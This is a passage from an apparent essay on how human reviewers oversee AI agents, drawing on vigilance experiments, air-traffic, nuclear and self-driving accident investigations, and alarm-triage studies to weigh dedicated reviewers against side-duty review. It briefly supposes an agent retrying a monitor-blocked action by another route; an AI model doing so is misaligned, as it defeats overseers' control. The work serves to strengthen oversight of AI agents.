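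The most promising remedy so far is to hand the task back to the person for a while. In an experiment in Morrison's collection, 18 non-pilots steered and managed fuel while supervising a program that looked after the gauges. Over 40 minutes, they caught only about 35% of the program's failures. One group then looked after the gauges by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only people with a poor record so far had to do this, and a control group carried on as before. After the program took over again, the first two groups caught about 62% of its failures on average. In the first ten minutes they caught 60%, compared with roughly 30% in the control group.

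The advantage faded over the following blocks, but a second turn half an hour after the first kept people's detection higher for the rest of the experiment. Pilots benefited too. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reported the main result. Giving everyone a turn worked about as well as giving one only to those who were doing badly.

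It isn't clear why this works. Doing a task by hand may remind people what failure looks like. But people also dealt with faults more often during the ten-minute manual block, because they had to handle every fault themselves, not just the ones the program missed. They got used to finding something when they looked. If the frequency of faults is what matters, an organisation could get the same benefit from seeded tests, without asking developers to write code by hand every half-hour.

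### People who only watch

The gauge experiments make a good case for dedicated reviewers, but much older research gives a reason for doubt. During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a blank clock face with a hand that jumped forward once a second. Twelve times in every half-hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped twice as far, and the observer had to press a key. Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that people caught about 84% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second. Their detection rate fell only slightly over the second hour.

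This is the vigilance decrement, and later researchers have found it in many other tasks. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on supervising automation, treats it as separate from complacency. Someone can lose the ability to pick out a rare signal without deciding that the system is safe. The review also cites several studies in which people couldn't sustain efficient attention for hours.

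*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) found the decrement in a more modern setting, a simulated self-driving car. Participants watched for hazards on the road for 40 minutes. They found 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and they reacted more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, although they only had to watch.

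A follow-up with 60 drivers also found a decline in accuracy, of between 7% and 21%, according to Electronics360. Participants passed a car waiting at a junction every two or four seconds. About one in 19 was dangerous because its front end stuck out about 38 centimetres into the lane. Simulated fog kept each car in view for only a third of a second. The main drop in detection came after the first ten minutes. Participants did better when the cars came less often and when participants knew which side of the road the next one would be on.

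People may act later when they supervise automation, as well as miss more problems. In a 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most drivers responded early to hazards when they were driving, but tended to wait and react when the car drove itself.

### When faults are rare

Someone who reads permission prompts or finished code can take as long as they like over each item, unlike someone watching a moving display. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, tested a task more like this kind of review. Participants looked at cluttered pictures, much like X-rays of luggage, and decided whether each one contained a tool. The researchers varied only how often a tool was present.

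| Share of pictures with a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When the tools were rare, people stopped searching sooner because nearly every picture had none, though the tools were no harder to see. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly makes people less willing to say a target is present, and hardly reduces their ability to tell targets from clutter. As a result, people miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

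By the formula for misses given earlier, a reviewer who raises false alarms on 5% of sound actions catches 64% of the faults. If months of approving sound actions make the same reviewer more reluctant to reject, so that they raise false alarms on only 1%, they catch 37% of the faults, even though their skill and the evidence are the same.

Dedicated reviewers are also prone to this effect. Participants in these searches had no other task, and Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport security screeners. An automated monitor that screens out sound actions might protect reviewers better than having no other duties, because problems would make up a larger share of the actions left to review, giving reviewers more reason to keep looking.

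Wolfe and colleagues also found that people missed fewer targets when targets became rare again if they had short bursts in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. During the ten-minute turn at the gauges, people similarly faced a burst of frequent faults and saw immediately when they had caught one.

### Boredom and distraction

A dedicated reviewer may not need to avoid all other activities. Mary Cummings and colleagues tested this in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013). Participants spent four hours supervising simulated unmanned vehicles that rarely needed them. Many talked, ate, read or looked at their phones. The best performer stayed focused nearly all the time, but others who did almost as well were distracted for about 30% of it.

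The experiment doesn't show that distraction helps. Perhaps some people were good enough at the task to be distracted without doing worse. The vehicles also often didn't need immediate attention, unlike a hazard that appears for a third of a second. Still, the result casts doubt on judging reviewers by whether they are looking at the screen.

People's minds can wander while they supervise automation even when they have no other task to distract them. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found this in 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory. The researchers had expected more mind wandering when the automated system was more reliable, but its reliability made no difference. Making a system fail more often might therefore reduce complacency without reducing mind wandering.

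Researchers disagree about why watching automation is hard. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, emphasise that supervising a partly automated car on a motorway gives people too little to do, so their attention drifts. Others argue that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. The follow-up with 60 drivers supports the second view, since people did worse when they had more cars to judge and reported a high workload.

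The two explanations imply opposite remedies. If reviewers are underloaded, giving them other light work could help, and review as a side duty might even have an advantage over review as the only task. If they are overloaded, they need fewer items to judge and more breaks. Both explanations could be right, but about different jobs. An analyst who waits two hours for an alert has a different problem from one who classifies an agent action every four seconds, and an organisation can tell which problem it has by looking at the review queue.

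### Why people who only watched did well in some experiments and badly in others

The experiments with a single task differed in more than their results.

| Experiment | What people had to catch | How often it came | Length of watch | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | A pointer off-centre for up to ten seconds | Several times a session | Half-hour sessions | Very efficient |
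| Molloy and Parasuraman, engine display | An engine malfunction | Once | Half an hour | No decline |
| Mackworth | A double jump of a clock hand | 12 times every half-hour | Two hours | Fell from 84% to about 72% |
| Follow-up with 60 drivers | A car slightly over the line, in view for a third of a second | 8 or 16 times every ten minutes | 40 minutes | Fell, mostly after the first ten minutes |

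The number of faults per hour doesn't explain the pattern, because the drivers saw the most faults and still got worse, while people who watched the engine display for a single failure didn't get worse. The length of the watch doesn't explain it either, at least up to half an hour, because the drivers got worse sooner than that. Whether people expected faults can't explain much of it, since people in all these experiments knew they were looking for them.

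Differences in how visible the signals were fit the results better. A displaced pointer stayed out of place for ten seconds, so someone whose mind wandered for five could still catch it. A clock hand's double jump or a car in the fog disappeared almost at once, and people had to tell it apart from hundreds of harmless events that looked nearly the same. In Mackworth's test, only one jump in 150 was a signal. In Wolfe's searches, people missed more faulty items when these were a tiny share of the total, even if the items stayed on the screen.

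This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experiments used different tasks and different people. It suggests that dedicated review of AI agents should work best on faults that are clear once someone looks, stay visible for a while, and aren't buried among thousands of similar but correct actions. A developer with other work would often miss such faults. If faults are subtle and rare, a dedicated reviewer will miss many of them too.

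In the earlier example of five-minute faults, the developer caught more than the dedicated reviewer only if the reviewer's recognition rate fell from 80% to below 20%. Mackworth's observers lost about 12 percentage points over two hours. A relative fall of 30%, as in the self-driving car study, would take the reviewer from 80% to 56%, still nearly three times the developer's 20%. So the laboratory evidence favours the dedicated reviewer, even a tired one, for faults that can be caught only briefly. Permission prompts stay open until someone answers them, so there the comparison depends on how carefully each person reads.

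### From the laboratory to a job

These percentages are unlikely to hold in an office, because most participants were students or other novices and nothing bad happened if they missed a fault. The pilots in Morrison's collection caught more faults than the non-pilots, which shows that the detection rate depends on who takes part. But the pilots also caught fewer faults when they supervised the program, which makes it more likely that detection would drop in an office too.

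The sessions were also short. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, a 2024 study of students and research staff, notes that the changes it found over ten-minute simulated drives might take longer to appear in a real car, which is more engaging. If so, laboratory results would overstate the problem in the first half-hour. But Bailey and Scerbo's participants were still getting worse over three sessions, so a reviewer who has supervised a reliable agent for six months may be more complacent than anyone in these experiments. Sessions of an hour or two can't show how far such a decline would go, or whether weekends, rotation and an occasional real incident would reverse it.

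The tasks also leave out the main advantage of review as a side duty, which is that the person who gave an agent its task knows what they wanted. Spotting a pointer in the wrong place doesn't require that knowledge, so the experiments probably overstate what a developer's team would gain by handing review to someone else.

Rare failures are especially hard to study. The review of mind wandering mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, whereas the people at the gauges had to catch a failure at least once every five minutes on average. Researchers can make failures rarer by giving each participant only one, but each participant then provides a single result, caught or missed. Such an experiment needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true detection rates of 80% and 60%. Each group would be more than three times the size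 of the whole first gauge experiment.

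## Accident investigations and regulators' studies of combined roles

Accident investigations cover much of what laboratory experiments leave out, including experienced people in their usual jobs, long shifts, and potentially fatal mistakes. But investigators can't rerun an accident with the work arranged differently, so they can only work out who was doing what at each moment and judge whether another arrangement would have helped. US agencies have done this for a control tower where one person held two positions, for an engineering post that many nuclear plants merged with another job, and for a self-driving test car that went out with one operator instead of two.

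### One controller for planes and helicopters

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reached its conclusions a year later. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

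The tower has one position, called local control, for planes landing or taking off, and another for helicopters passing through. That evening, one controller worked both. The tower's procedures named hours when the positions should normally be separate, but left the decision to the operations supervisor. The positions were already combined when that supervisor came on duty. Investigators never found out why, because since June 2024 the procedures had not required anyone to record the reason.

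| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 to 15 minutes | The controller has ten aircraft, five of them helicopters, and feels "a little overwhelmed". He considers asking for a second controller, but then a helicopter leaves and he carries on. |
| 2 minutes | He tells the helicopter's crew about the airliner. They reply that they can see it and ask to keep clear of it by eye. He agrees. |
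| 90 seconds | He now has 12 aircraft. |
| 20 seconds | An automatic conflict alert has just sounded. He asks the helicopter's crew whether they can see the airliner, and tells them to pass behind it. They ask again to keep clear by eye, and he agrees. |
| 0 | He is talking to another plane. |

In the last two minutes, the controller and the pilots exchanged 29 radio messages, about one every four seconds. He had to keep track of 12 aircraft, six of which were in contact with him during that time. He had meant to warn the airliner's crew about the helicopter, but other tasks kept coming first and he never did. Some of his words were also lost, because interference removed "circling" from his description of the airliner's path and the helicopter's crew pressed their microphone button just as he told them to pass behind the airliner.

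The controller noticed the conflict. The clearest failure was in the last of the three rates that make up oversight quality, the share of detections that someone acts on correctly and in time. Investigators concluded that he should have sent both crews a safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. He asked a question instead, perhaps because that took less thought than composing an alert. Most laboratory experiments on divided attention count missed faults, so they leave out the harm that occurs when someone notices a problem but responds badly.

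The controller had an assistant, whose main job was to watch for conflicts and point them out. Because he held both positions, she also had to monitor the plane and helicopter radio frequencies. When the alert sounded, she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. Investigators thought she should have watched the aircraft and left the notes until traffic eased. But combining the positions had added to her work as well as his, so she was busiest when he most needed her help spotting conflicts. A second reviewer may help less than expected if the same surge in work overloads both reviewers.

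The supervisor had been working for over four hours, more than two of them in the supervisor's position. The controllers' union agreement limits controllers to two hours without a break but doesn't cover supervisors. He told investigators that a second controller hadn't been needed in the last hour because the tower was handling only one helicopter at a time, but it had handled as many as five at once. Investigators concluded that his long time in the position and his complacency had probably made him less alert.

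The controller could have asked for help himself, and said he would have if two more helicopters had arrived. But in the last 90 seconds he had as many helicopters as at the earlier peak, five, and two more planes than he had then. His total workload had passed that peak without meeting his own condition for asking for help, and he had hardly any time left to hand over to someone else. The tower had no guidance on when to ask for relief. If it had set a limit on the total number of aircraft beforehand, the decision would have depended less on the judgement of two people who were overloaded or tired.

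### How much the combined position mattered

The tower combined the two positions even though it had enough people on duty to fill both. Investigators concluded that this had raised the controller's workload and harmed his performance, and that the traffic required two controllers. They were more cautious about whether a second controller would have prevented the collision, writing that with a separate helicopter controller, the helicopter's crew "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory".

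Some of the tower's controllers preferred to hold both positions, because they had a better overall picture and didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. That argument has some merit in this case, because separate positions would have put the two aircraft that collided under different controllers. One controller would have had seven planes and the other five helicopters, and one of them would have had to notice a conflict with the other's traffic. Controllers also saw advantages in separate positions, such as a less crowded radio frequency and another person scanning the sky.

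The collision had many other causes. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* first lists failures by the Federal Aviation Administration, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, failed to review it regularly, and ignored recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots to avoid each other by eye, and the helicopter's crew failed to do so. The helicopter was also above the route's maximum altitude, because the Army had not made sure that pilots knew how far their altimeters could be wrong. The report also lists the tower team's workload, but a second controller would not have moved the route or corrected the altimeter.

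Even a controller with less to do might have reacted slowly. Katherine Wilson told the Board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that pilots had kept clear of each other by eye so often that controllers came to expect it. Conflict alerts were also common at the airport, and the system presented them the same way regardless of severity, so controllers may have become less sensitive to them.

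### An independent advisor in the control room

During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators didn't realise that a valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. The supervisor of the next shift was the first to suspect it, more than two hours after the valve had opened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then required plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who would assess what was going wrong and advise the crew while the operators ran the plant.

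The NRC's *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) draws on the psychologist James Reason to explain why a newcomer may see what the crew has missed. Someone who presses the wrong button can often tell, because the result isn't what they intended. But if they have misunderstood the situation, their actions may go as planned, with no sign that the plan is wrong. In one set of simulated emergencies, operators noticed none of their own misdiagnoses, and only someone new to the situation spotted them.

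A developer who has misunderstood a bug has the same difficulty when reviewing an agent's fix. The fix matches what they asked for, so checking it against their request won't reveal the misunderstanding.

Hanauer (1981), then head of the NRC's human factors division, wrote in *Staffing of Fire Brigade* that plants should not give the advisor fire brigade duties. He reasoned that the control room would need the advisor's expertise during an emergency.

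### The argument for merging the posts

By 1984, the NRC was considering whether to let plants combine the advisor's job with that of a senior reactor operator, who supervises the controls. Jesse Ebersole, a member of its advisory committee, objected that the advisor would lose their independent view. He compared the advisor to a flight engineer and argued that a third person in the cockpit would have prevented the 1982 crash of an Air Florida jet into a Washington bridge.

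The regulator's staff checked the comparison and replied in a set of letters from the NRC (1984). The NTSB's lead investigator told them that a third crew member would not have prevented the crash. A presidential task force had also concluded in 1981 that safety didn't justify adding a third person to two-person jet crews. The staff conceded that someone with both roles would find it harder to keep a different perspective, but said that such a person would combine engineering knowledge with experience of running the plant, and that the crew would be more willing to accept their advice. David Ward, another committee member, wanted to eventually drop the separate post because he thought a second engineer would act as a "back-seat driver" in an emergency.

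In 1985, the NRC allowed plants either to merge the advisor's post with another or to keep a separate advisor. It encouraged plants to merge the posts in a letter, *Policy Statement on Engineering Expertise on Shift* (1986), and hoped that the shift supervisor would eventually serve as the advisor. Plants that kept a separate advisor were supposed to involve that person in the shift's work, for example by having them read the logs and attend handovers.

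A survey in 1991 showed how plants had used this freedom. At 32 reactor units, a senior operator always doubled as the advisor, while 79 had a separate one, according to a staff paper that Partlow (1992), in *Collateral Duties of Shift Engineer (Shift Technical Adviser) as Fire Brigade Leader*, sent to one of the plants. At 20 of those 79, the separate advisor was only on call. Some were on call for 24 hours at a time and slept at the plant. The staff found a different weakness in each arrangement:

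| Arrangement | What it offers | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Senior operator doubles as advisor | Knows the plant and its current state; has the crew's trust | The crew loses an operator in an emergency, and the advisor may not have an independent view |
| Separate advisor on shift | Has time to assess the whole situation | The crew may not trust the advisor |
| Separate advisor on call | Can spend time elsewhere between events | May not know the plant's current state, and takes up to ten minutes to arrive |

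Whether ten minutes is too long depends on how fast an accident develops. Ten minutes would have been soon enough at Three Mile Island, where the valve stood open for over two hours, but at Reagan National only about two minutes passed between the controller's first warning and the collision.

### Two duties that one emergency can trigger

The Vermont Yankee plant planned to have its advisor lead the fire brigade. Fires are rare, but one can damage the reactor's systems, and the crew then needs someone to fight the fire and someone else to assess the accident at the same time. The NRC told the plant that the two roles were incompatible, but took no action while it reviewed its policy.

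Something similar could happen to an engineer who oversees an agent. If the agent brings down a service, the engineer has to restore it while also finding out what else the agent has done. A record of their workload on an ordinary day would not show this conflict.

An advisor with no formal second role could still be given one during an emergency. In June 1991, lightning struck the switchyard at the Yankee-Rowe plant, started a fire, cut off outside power and knocked out the normal telephones. After the crew had initially stabilised the plant, the shift supervisor sent the technical advisor, an engineer who was there to assess the accident, to another station to report to the plant manager on an emergency telephone.

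### How crews did in real events

NRC teams visited plants after 17 events between 1990 and 1992 to find out what had helped or hindered the crews. They usually stayed one to three days to interview staff and collect records. They concluded that combining the advisor's role with another had harmed some crews' performance by overloading the other senior operators and depriving the crew of an independent view.

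When a relief valve stuck open at the Dresden plant in Illinois, the senior operator who normally ran the control room became the advisor, and a colleague whose office was out of sight of the control panels took over. The advisor spent much of the time telephoning officials. The colleague wrongly ordered the crew to open some other valves, and nobody challenged the order.

The crew at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska had a separate advisor and another person who only handled communications. They diagnosed a stuck valve quickly and responded well, but they had also practised their emergency duties in every week of their refresher training, so staffing alone doesn't explain their performance. The crew at Crystal River in Florida also had a separate advisor, who was on call, as well as extra operators and a manager on shift, but they still made several mistakes, including declaring the emergency late.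 A separate reviewer gives the crew another chance to notice an error, but that person can miss it too.

At Catawba, the operators got help from an engineer who was not serving as an official advisor. He or she had come to the control room on unrelated business, remembered an earlier NRC notice, and helped them see what they had misunderstood. At Palo Verde, the investigators thought a 24-hour shift had made the advisor less effective. They also suspected that operators who watched control panels through 12-hour shifts without regular breaks had become less vigilant. Shifts that are too long can therefore remove much of the advantage of a dedicated post.

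The study also found that organisational problems contributed to six of the ten less successful responses and none of the six successful ones. The NRC could not clearly classify the remaining event. Five of the six events with organisational problems happened at plants owned by one company, Commonwealth Edison, which used the same dual-role arrangement at all of them, so the pattern could be due to something else about the company. Reason had also chosen the factors after looking at most of the events, because they separated the good responses from the bad. The NRC called the comparison highly subjective and warned that its events were not a random sample.

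### Why the NRC added no new requirement

In 1993, NRC staff reported that advisors were on call at 20 of the 79 sites with a separate advisor. The earlier paper had given the same figures, but for reactor units rather than sites. The staff doubted that on-call advisors could keep up with the state of the plant. According to NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing*, a history of the review, they also reported that some plants had advisors lead the fire brigade or handle communications during an emergency.

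In the nuclear industry's own survey, 110 of 113 plant licensees replied. All 110 said their staffing was adequate for the kind of events that had worried the regulator, although some had first added staff or reassigned duties. NRC's *Results of Shift Staffing Study* (1995) reports that researchers then visited seven plants and found that none had used a systematic method to decide how many people it needed.

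The researchers read each plant's procedures, interviewed staff, talked crews through two accidents, and walked through some of the tasks outside the control room. In one of the accidents, a fire led to a reactor shutdown with complications. Five of the seven plants used licensed operators in the fire brigade. Plants also often gave people emergency tasks that no regulation required, and radiation and chemistry technicians had a high workload in the exercises at all seven. Such exercises can reveal conflicting duties before an accident does, but results from seven volunteer plants don't establish how common the problem was.

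The NRC closed the review in 1996 without adding new requirements. Its staff thought the evidence was too weak to justify a rule for every plant and said they would deal with problems at individual plants as they came up. Nobody had shown that the merged post was safe or measured how often it led to worse decisions than a separate one.

Plants that apply under new licensing rules have even more freedom. They must give operators access to engineering expertise, but the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) allows a member of the shift crew to provide it as a second role. An engineer elsewhere can also provide it if they have similar data to the crew and can respond quickly (the NRC has previously accepted ten minutes). One engineer may cover several plants of similar design, provided the applicant has analysed the engineer's workload and awareness of each plant. The NRC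 expects these new reactors to need few or no critical actions by operators in an emergency, so this flexibility may not be safe in other settings.

The guidance still warns against jobs with conflicting responsibilities. Its example is a senior operator who is supposed to keep an overview of the plant but also has to operate it. It also says the engineer should know which equipment is out of service and what major work is under way. An on-call reviewer of AI agents would need similar information, such as a list of what each agent is working on and which systems it can change.

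### From two operators to one in a test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had previously put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other followed the system's display and labelled events for engineers to study later. In late 2017, Uber removed the second person, so the remaining operator had to watch the road, monitor the system and label events on a dashboard screen.

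The car was travelling at 43 miles an hour when its sensors first registered the pedestrian, about six seconds before impact, according to Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the early findings. The system detected a need for hard braking 1.3 seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled computer-controlled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving and relied on the operator to step in. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the carmaker's own collision warning and emergency braking were also off.

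The operator of Uber's automated test car was looking at her phone until about a second before it hit a pedestrian. She had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB. The agency's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also attributes the crash partly to Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against automation complacency.

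The Board found that a simpler display had made the system easier to supervise, but that the change from two people to one had left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody to back her up. Uber could have used recordings to check whether operators were watching the road, but rarely did.

This crash doesn't prove that side duties are dangerous, because using the phone wasn't one of the operator's duties. Her job was close to that of a dedicated reviewer, since even the labelling was part of supervising the car. A reviewer with no other work won't necessarily use the time to watch, especially if they rarely have to intervene and nobody checks whether they are watching.

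A second person in the car might have seen the pedestrian, or told the operator to put the phone away. If two people each miss 30% of hazards, and their misses are independent, only 9% of hazards will be missed by both. In practice, misses are often linked, as when the same traffic kept both the controller and the assistant busy at Reagan National. Each person may also relax because the other is there. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it went back to two people in each car.

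### The rule for ships' lookouts

The International Maritime Organization's code for seafarers' training and watchkeeping requires that a ship's lookout be able to give the task their full attention, and forbids giving them duties that could interfere with it. The person steering doesn't count as the lookout, except on small ships where they have a clear view all round.

The code allows the officer in charge of the watch to be the only lookout in daylight, but only after considering the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers. Someone must also be available to come to the bridge immediately if the situation changes.

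The supervisor at Reagan National also had to consider the weather and traffic, but the procedures gave him no tool for weighing them. The lookout rule keeps the lookout separate from other duties by default and allows a combined role only when the officer is sure that it is safe. The rule reflects the judgement of experienced people, but its existence doesn't show how many collisions it prevents. A lookout also has to scan for anything that might appear, whereas an agent can stop and wait at a permission prompt, so some kinds of review may not need such a strict rule.

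### What accidents can't show

Accident investigators study shifts that ended in accidents. If a tower combined two positions for 80% of its working hours and this had no effect on safety, about four out of five accidents would still happen while one person held both. The fact that the positions were combined on the night of a collision is therefore weak evidence by itself that combining them contributed. The case against the arrangement at Reagan National depends on details such as the warning the controller never gave and the notes the assistant was taking.

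Hindsight can distort how investigators read those details. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who didn't know. Anyone who knows that the two aircraft were about to collide will find it obvious that the assistant should have stopped writing. She didn't know that, and on most evenings the notes would have done no harm. Investigators can reduce this bias by asking what the person could see at the time and what the rules required, but they can't remove it entirely because they already know the outcome.

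Controllers who liked the combined position were probably thinking of the many shifts on which it had worked well. To compare the two arrangements properly, researchers would need to count those shifts too, and they would need a lot of accidents. If a tower combined the positions half the time and this doubled the risk, two-thirds of its accidents would happen in combined hours. Researchers would need nearly 70 accidents to have an 80% chance of telling that apart from an even split.

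Near misses are more common than accidents, so researchers could learn from them much sooner. But supervisors tend to combine positions when traffic is light, which would make the arrangement look safer than it is. A fair comparison would need hours with similar traffic and a record of who held which position. The NTSB has recommended that US towers log each time someone combines another position with local control, and why. AI labs could similarly record whether each reviewer had another job at the time, then compare how many faults reviewers with and without one missed on similar agent work.

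## Field studies of alert triage in security, hospitals and software teams

Security teams, hospital wards and software companies all use automated monitors that flag possible problems for a person to judge. Some of these people only review alerts, while others also look after patients or write code. Accidents are too rare to show which staffing arrangement is safest, but alerts arrive all day, and researchers can count what people do with them.

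### What a stream of mostly false alarms teaches

Suppose an organisation runs 10,000 agent sessions in a month, and 10 of them go badly wrong. An automated monitor catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound sessions | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| **All sessions** | **109** | **9,891** | **10,000** |

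The monitor classifies 99% of the sessions correctly, but only one alert in 12 is real. It catches nine of the 10 bad sessions, but it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 sound ones by mistake.

Anyone who reads these alerts will soon learn that dismissing them is nearly always right. A person who dismissed all 109 unread would be right 92% of the time, and might never hear about the nine mistakes unless someone traced the damage back to the dismissed alerts.

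The alerts are still worth reading. If reading one costs $5 of someone's time and a careful reader recognises 80% of the real ones, reading pays off when a missed bad session costs more than about $76. But a reviewer who bears only 1/25 of the loss, as in the earlier example, would gain from reading only if the total loss from a miss were more than about $1,900.

A monitor that caught every bad session would add just one real alert to the queue. Reducing the share of sound sessions wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would shrink the queue to 19 alerts, nearly half of them real. But the easiest way to get fewer false alarms is to make the monitor less sensitive, which means missing more bad sessions. Suppose the less sensitive monitor catches seven bad sessions instead of nine, but the shorter queue raises the reviewer's detection rate from 60% to 80%. The reviewer then catches an average of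 5.6 bad sessions a month instead of 5.4, with less than a sixth of the reading.

### Security analysts who triage alarms full time

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in such centres and interviewed 21 people from seven centres. Fourteen of the survey respondents agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed.

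The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. One survey respondent thought one in 100 of the alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another thought one in four was.

Many of these alarms are what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects something the organisation has good reason to allow. For example, a tool may keep flagging an old version of Java that a company knows it is running. Other alarms come from crude rules. One rule looked for the database command "drop table" and raised an alarm whenever a certain customer sold furniture with that name.

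Telling these apart takes knowledge of the organisation. Analysts in one centre investigated a surge of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about. Whoever installed the tool could have explained the traffic at once, just as the person who gave an agent its task can often explain what it did.

The distinction may also explain a disagreement in the research. In a 2019 study, Kokulu and colleagues found that people in security centres didn't consider false positives a significant problem. If they didn't count benign triggers as false positives, they could have had few false positives and still spent most of their day on harmless alarms.

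Having a dedicated team doesn't guarantee that someone will act on a real alarm. In 2013, attackers installed software on the retailer Target's network to steal customers' credit card data. Alahmadi and colleagues describe how a new detection tool raised an alarm, which a security team in Bangalore passed to another in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis team did nothing. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Many security centres avoid automatic responses because responding to a false alarm could disrupt the business.

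*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested how many real threats analysts recognise, which interviews can't show. Twelve full-time analysts at a security operations centre in German-speaking Europe had 30 minutes to judge six cases from the centre's past alarms, using their usual tools, and to explain each decision.

Of the analysts' 72 judgements, 60 were correct, but only 22 came with a valid explanation. On the two cases chosen as real threats, 19 of 24 judgements (79%) were right. That probably overstates the detection rate in everyday work, because a third of the test cases were real threats, far more than in a typical queue, and people miss more when targets are rare. On the other hand, the analysts had only about five minutes for each case, which may have lowered their accuracy.

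Eleven analysts correctly dismissed an alarm caused by a developer's normal work, but only one could explain why it was harmless. They did better when a single fact settled the matter. All 12 correctly dismissed an alarm set off by a routine security scan, and eight explained it properly, helped by a database that identified the machine as the scanner. Poor explanations make careful judgement hard to distinguish from habit, though they don't prove that someone was guessing, because experienced people can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it.

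Several analysts complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the database. One of the weaker explanations was that everything was OK because the system had prevented the action. A reviewer of AI agents could make the same mistake when a monitor blocks an action, since the agent may try to do the same thing another way.

Moosmann and colleagues also searched 257 documents for earlier studies that asked working analysts to triage alarms and explain their decisions. They found one, with four participants. Their own study gives a rough benchmark for dedicated analysts, but it doesn't show whether they do better than IT staff who triage alarms alongside other work, because it had no comparison group of such staff.

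### Heart monitors with and without a dedicated watcher

Hospitals come closer to a direct comparison, because some employ monitor watchers to look at patients' heart rhythms on screens, while others leave this to the nurses who care for the patients. The rhythms come from sensors worn by many patients outside intensive care (telemetry). In a survey cited in *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (2017), 47% of 3,744 respondents worked in hospitals with monitor watchers. The two arrangements can overlap, because some watchers are nurses who also care for patients.

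A hospital might want a separate person to watch the monitors because of the number of alarms. At an urban teaching hospital described by NEJM Journal Watch, an average of 66 monitored patients set off an alert about every four minutes. A study included in AAMI's *Alarms Research* counted about 96 alarms per patient per day, although half the patients had 34 or fewer. When researchers checked the alarms of 30 patients, only 34% of the critical ones were real.

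In a 1997 study of a 26-bed heart unit, Marjorie Funk and colleagues compared nine months in which a nurse did nothing but watch the monitors with nine months in which each nurse watched the monitors for their own patients. The unit treated about 1,200 patients in each period. Deaths, transfers to intensive care and most of the dangerous heart rhythms did not differ significantly between the periods, according to *Does your telemetry unit need a monitor watcher?*, a summary of the study with a comment by the nursing professor Leslie Hoffman.

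Only 10 patients died in the whole study, too few to rule out that the watcher made a difference. If a watcher halved a death rate that low, researchers would need about 11,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

Two results did differ. There were 73 episodes of a dangerously fast rhythm with a watcher and 99 without, but 101 episodes of a dangerously slow rhythm with a watcher and 60 without. Hoffman suggests that the watcher spotted early signs of the fast rhythm in time for staff to prevent it. The increase in slow rhythms is harder to interpret because the study counted them only if they led to treatment. A watcher who noticed more of them could have raised the count without any patient being worse off.

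In a larger study that looked at detection more directly, *Monitor-Watcher Use, Nurses’ Knowledge of Electrocardiographic Monitoring, and Arrhythmia Detection*, Funk, Fennie and colleagues (2021) examined 37 heart units in 17 hospitals, 13 of which had watchers. Over five days, they compared the abnormal rhythms stored in the monitors of 1,189 patients with nurses' written records. The records were no more accurate in units with watchers. But the hospitals had not assigned watchers at random, and units with sicker patients or busier nurses may have been more likely to have them. Watchers may also have noticed abnormal rhythms that nurses never recorded.

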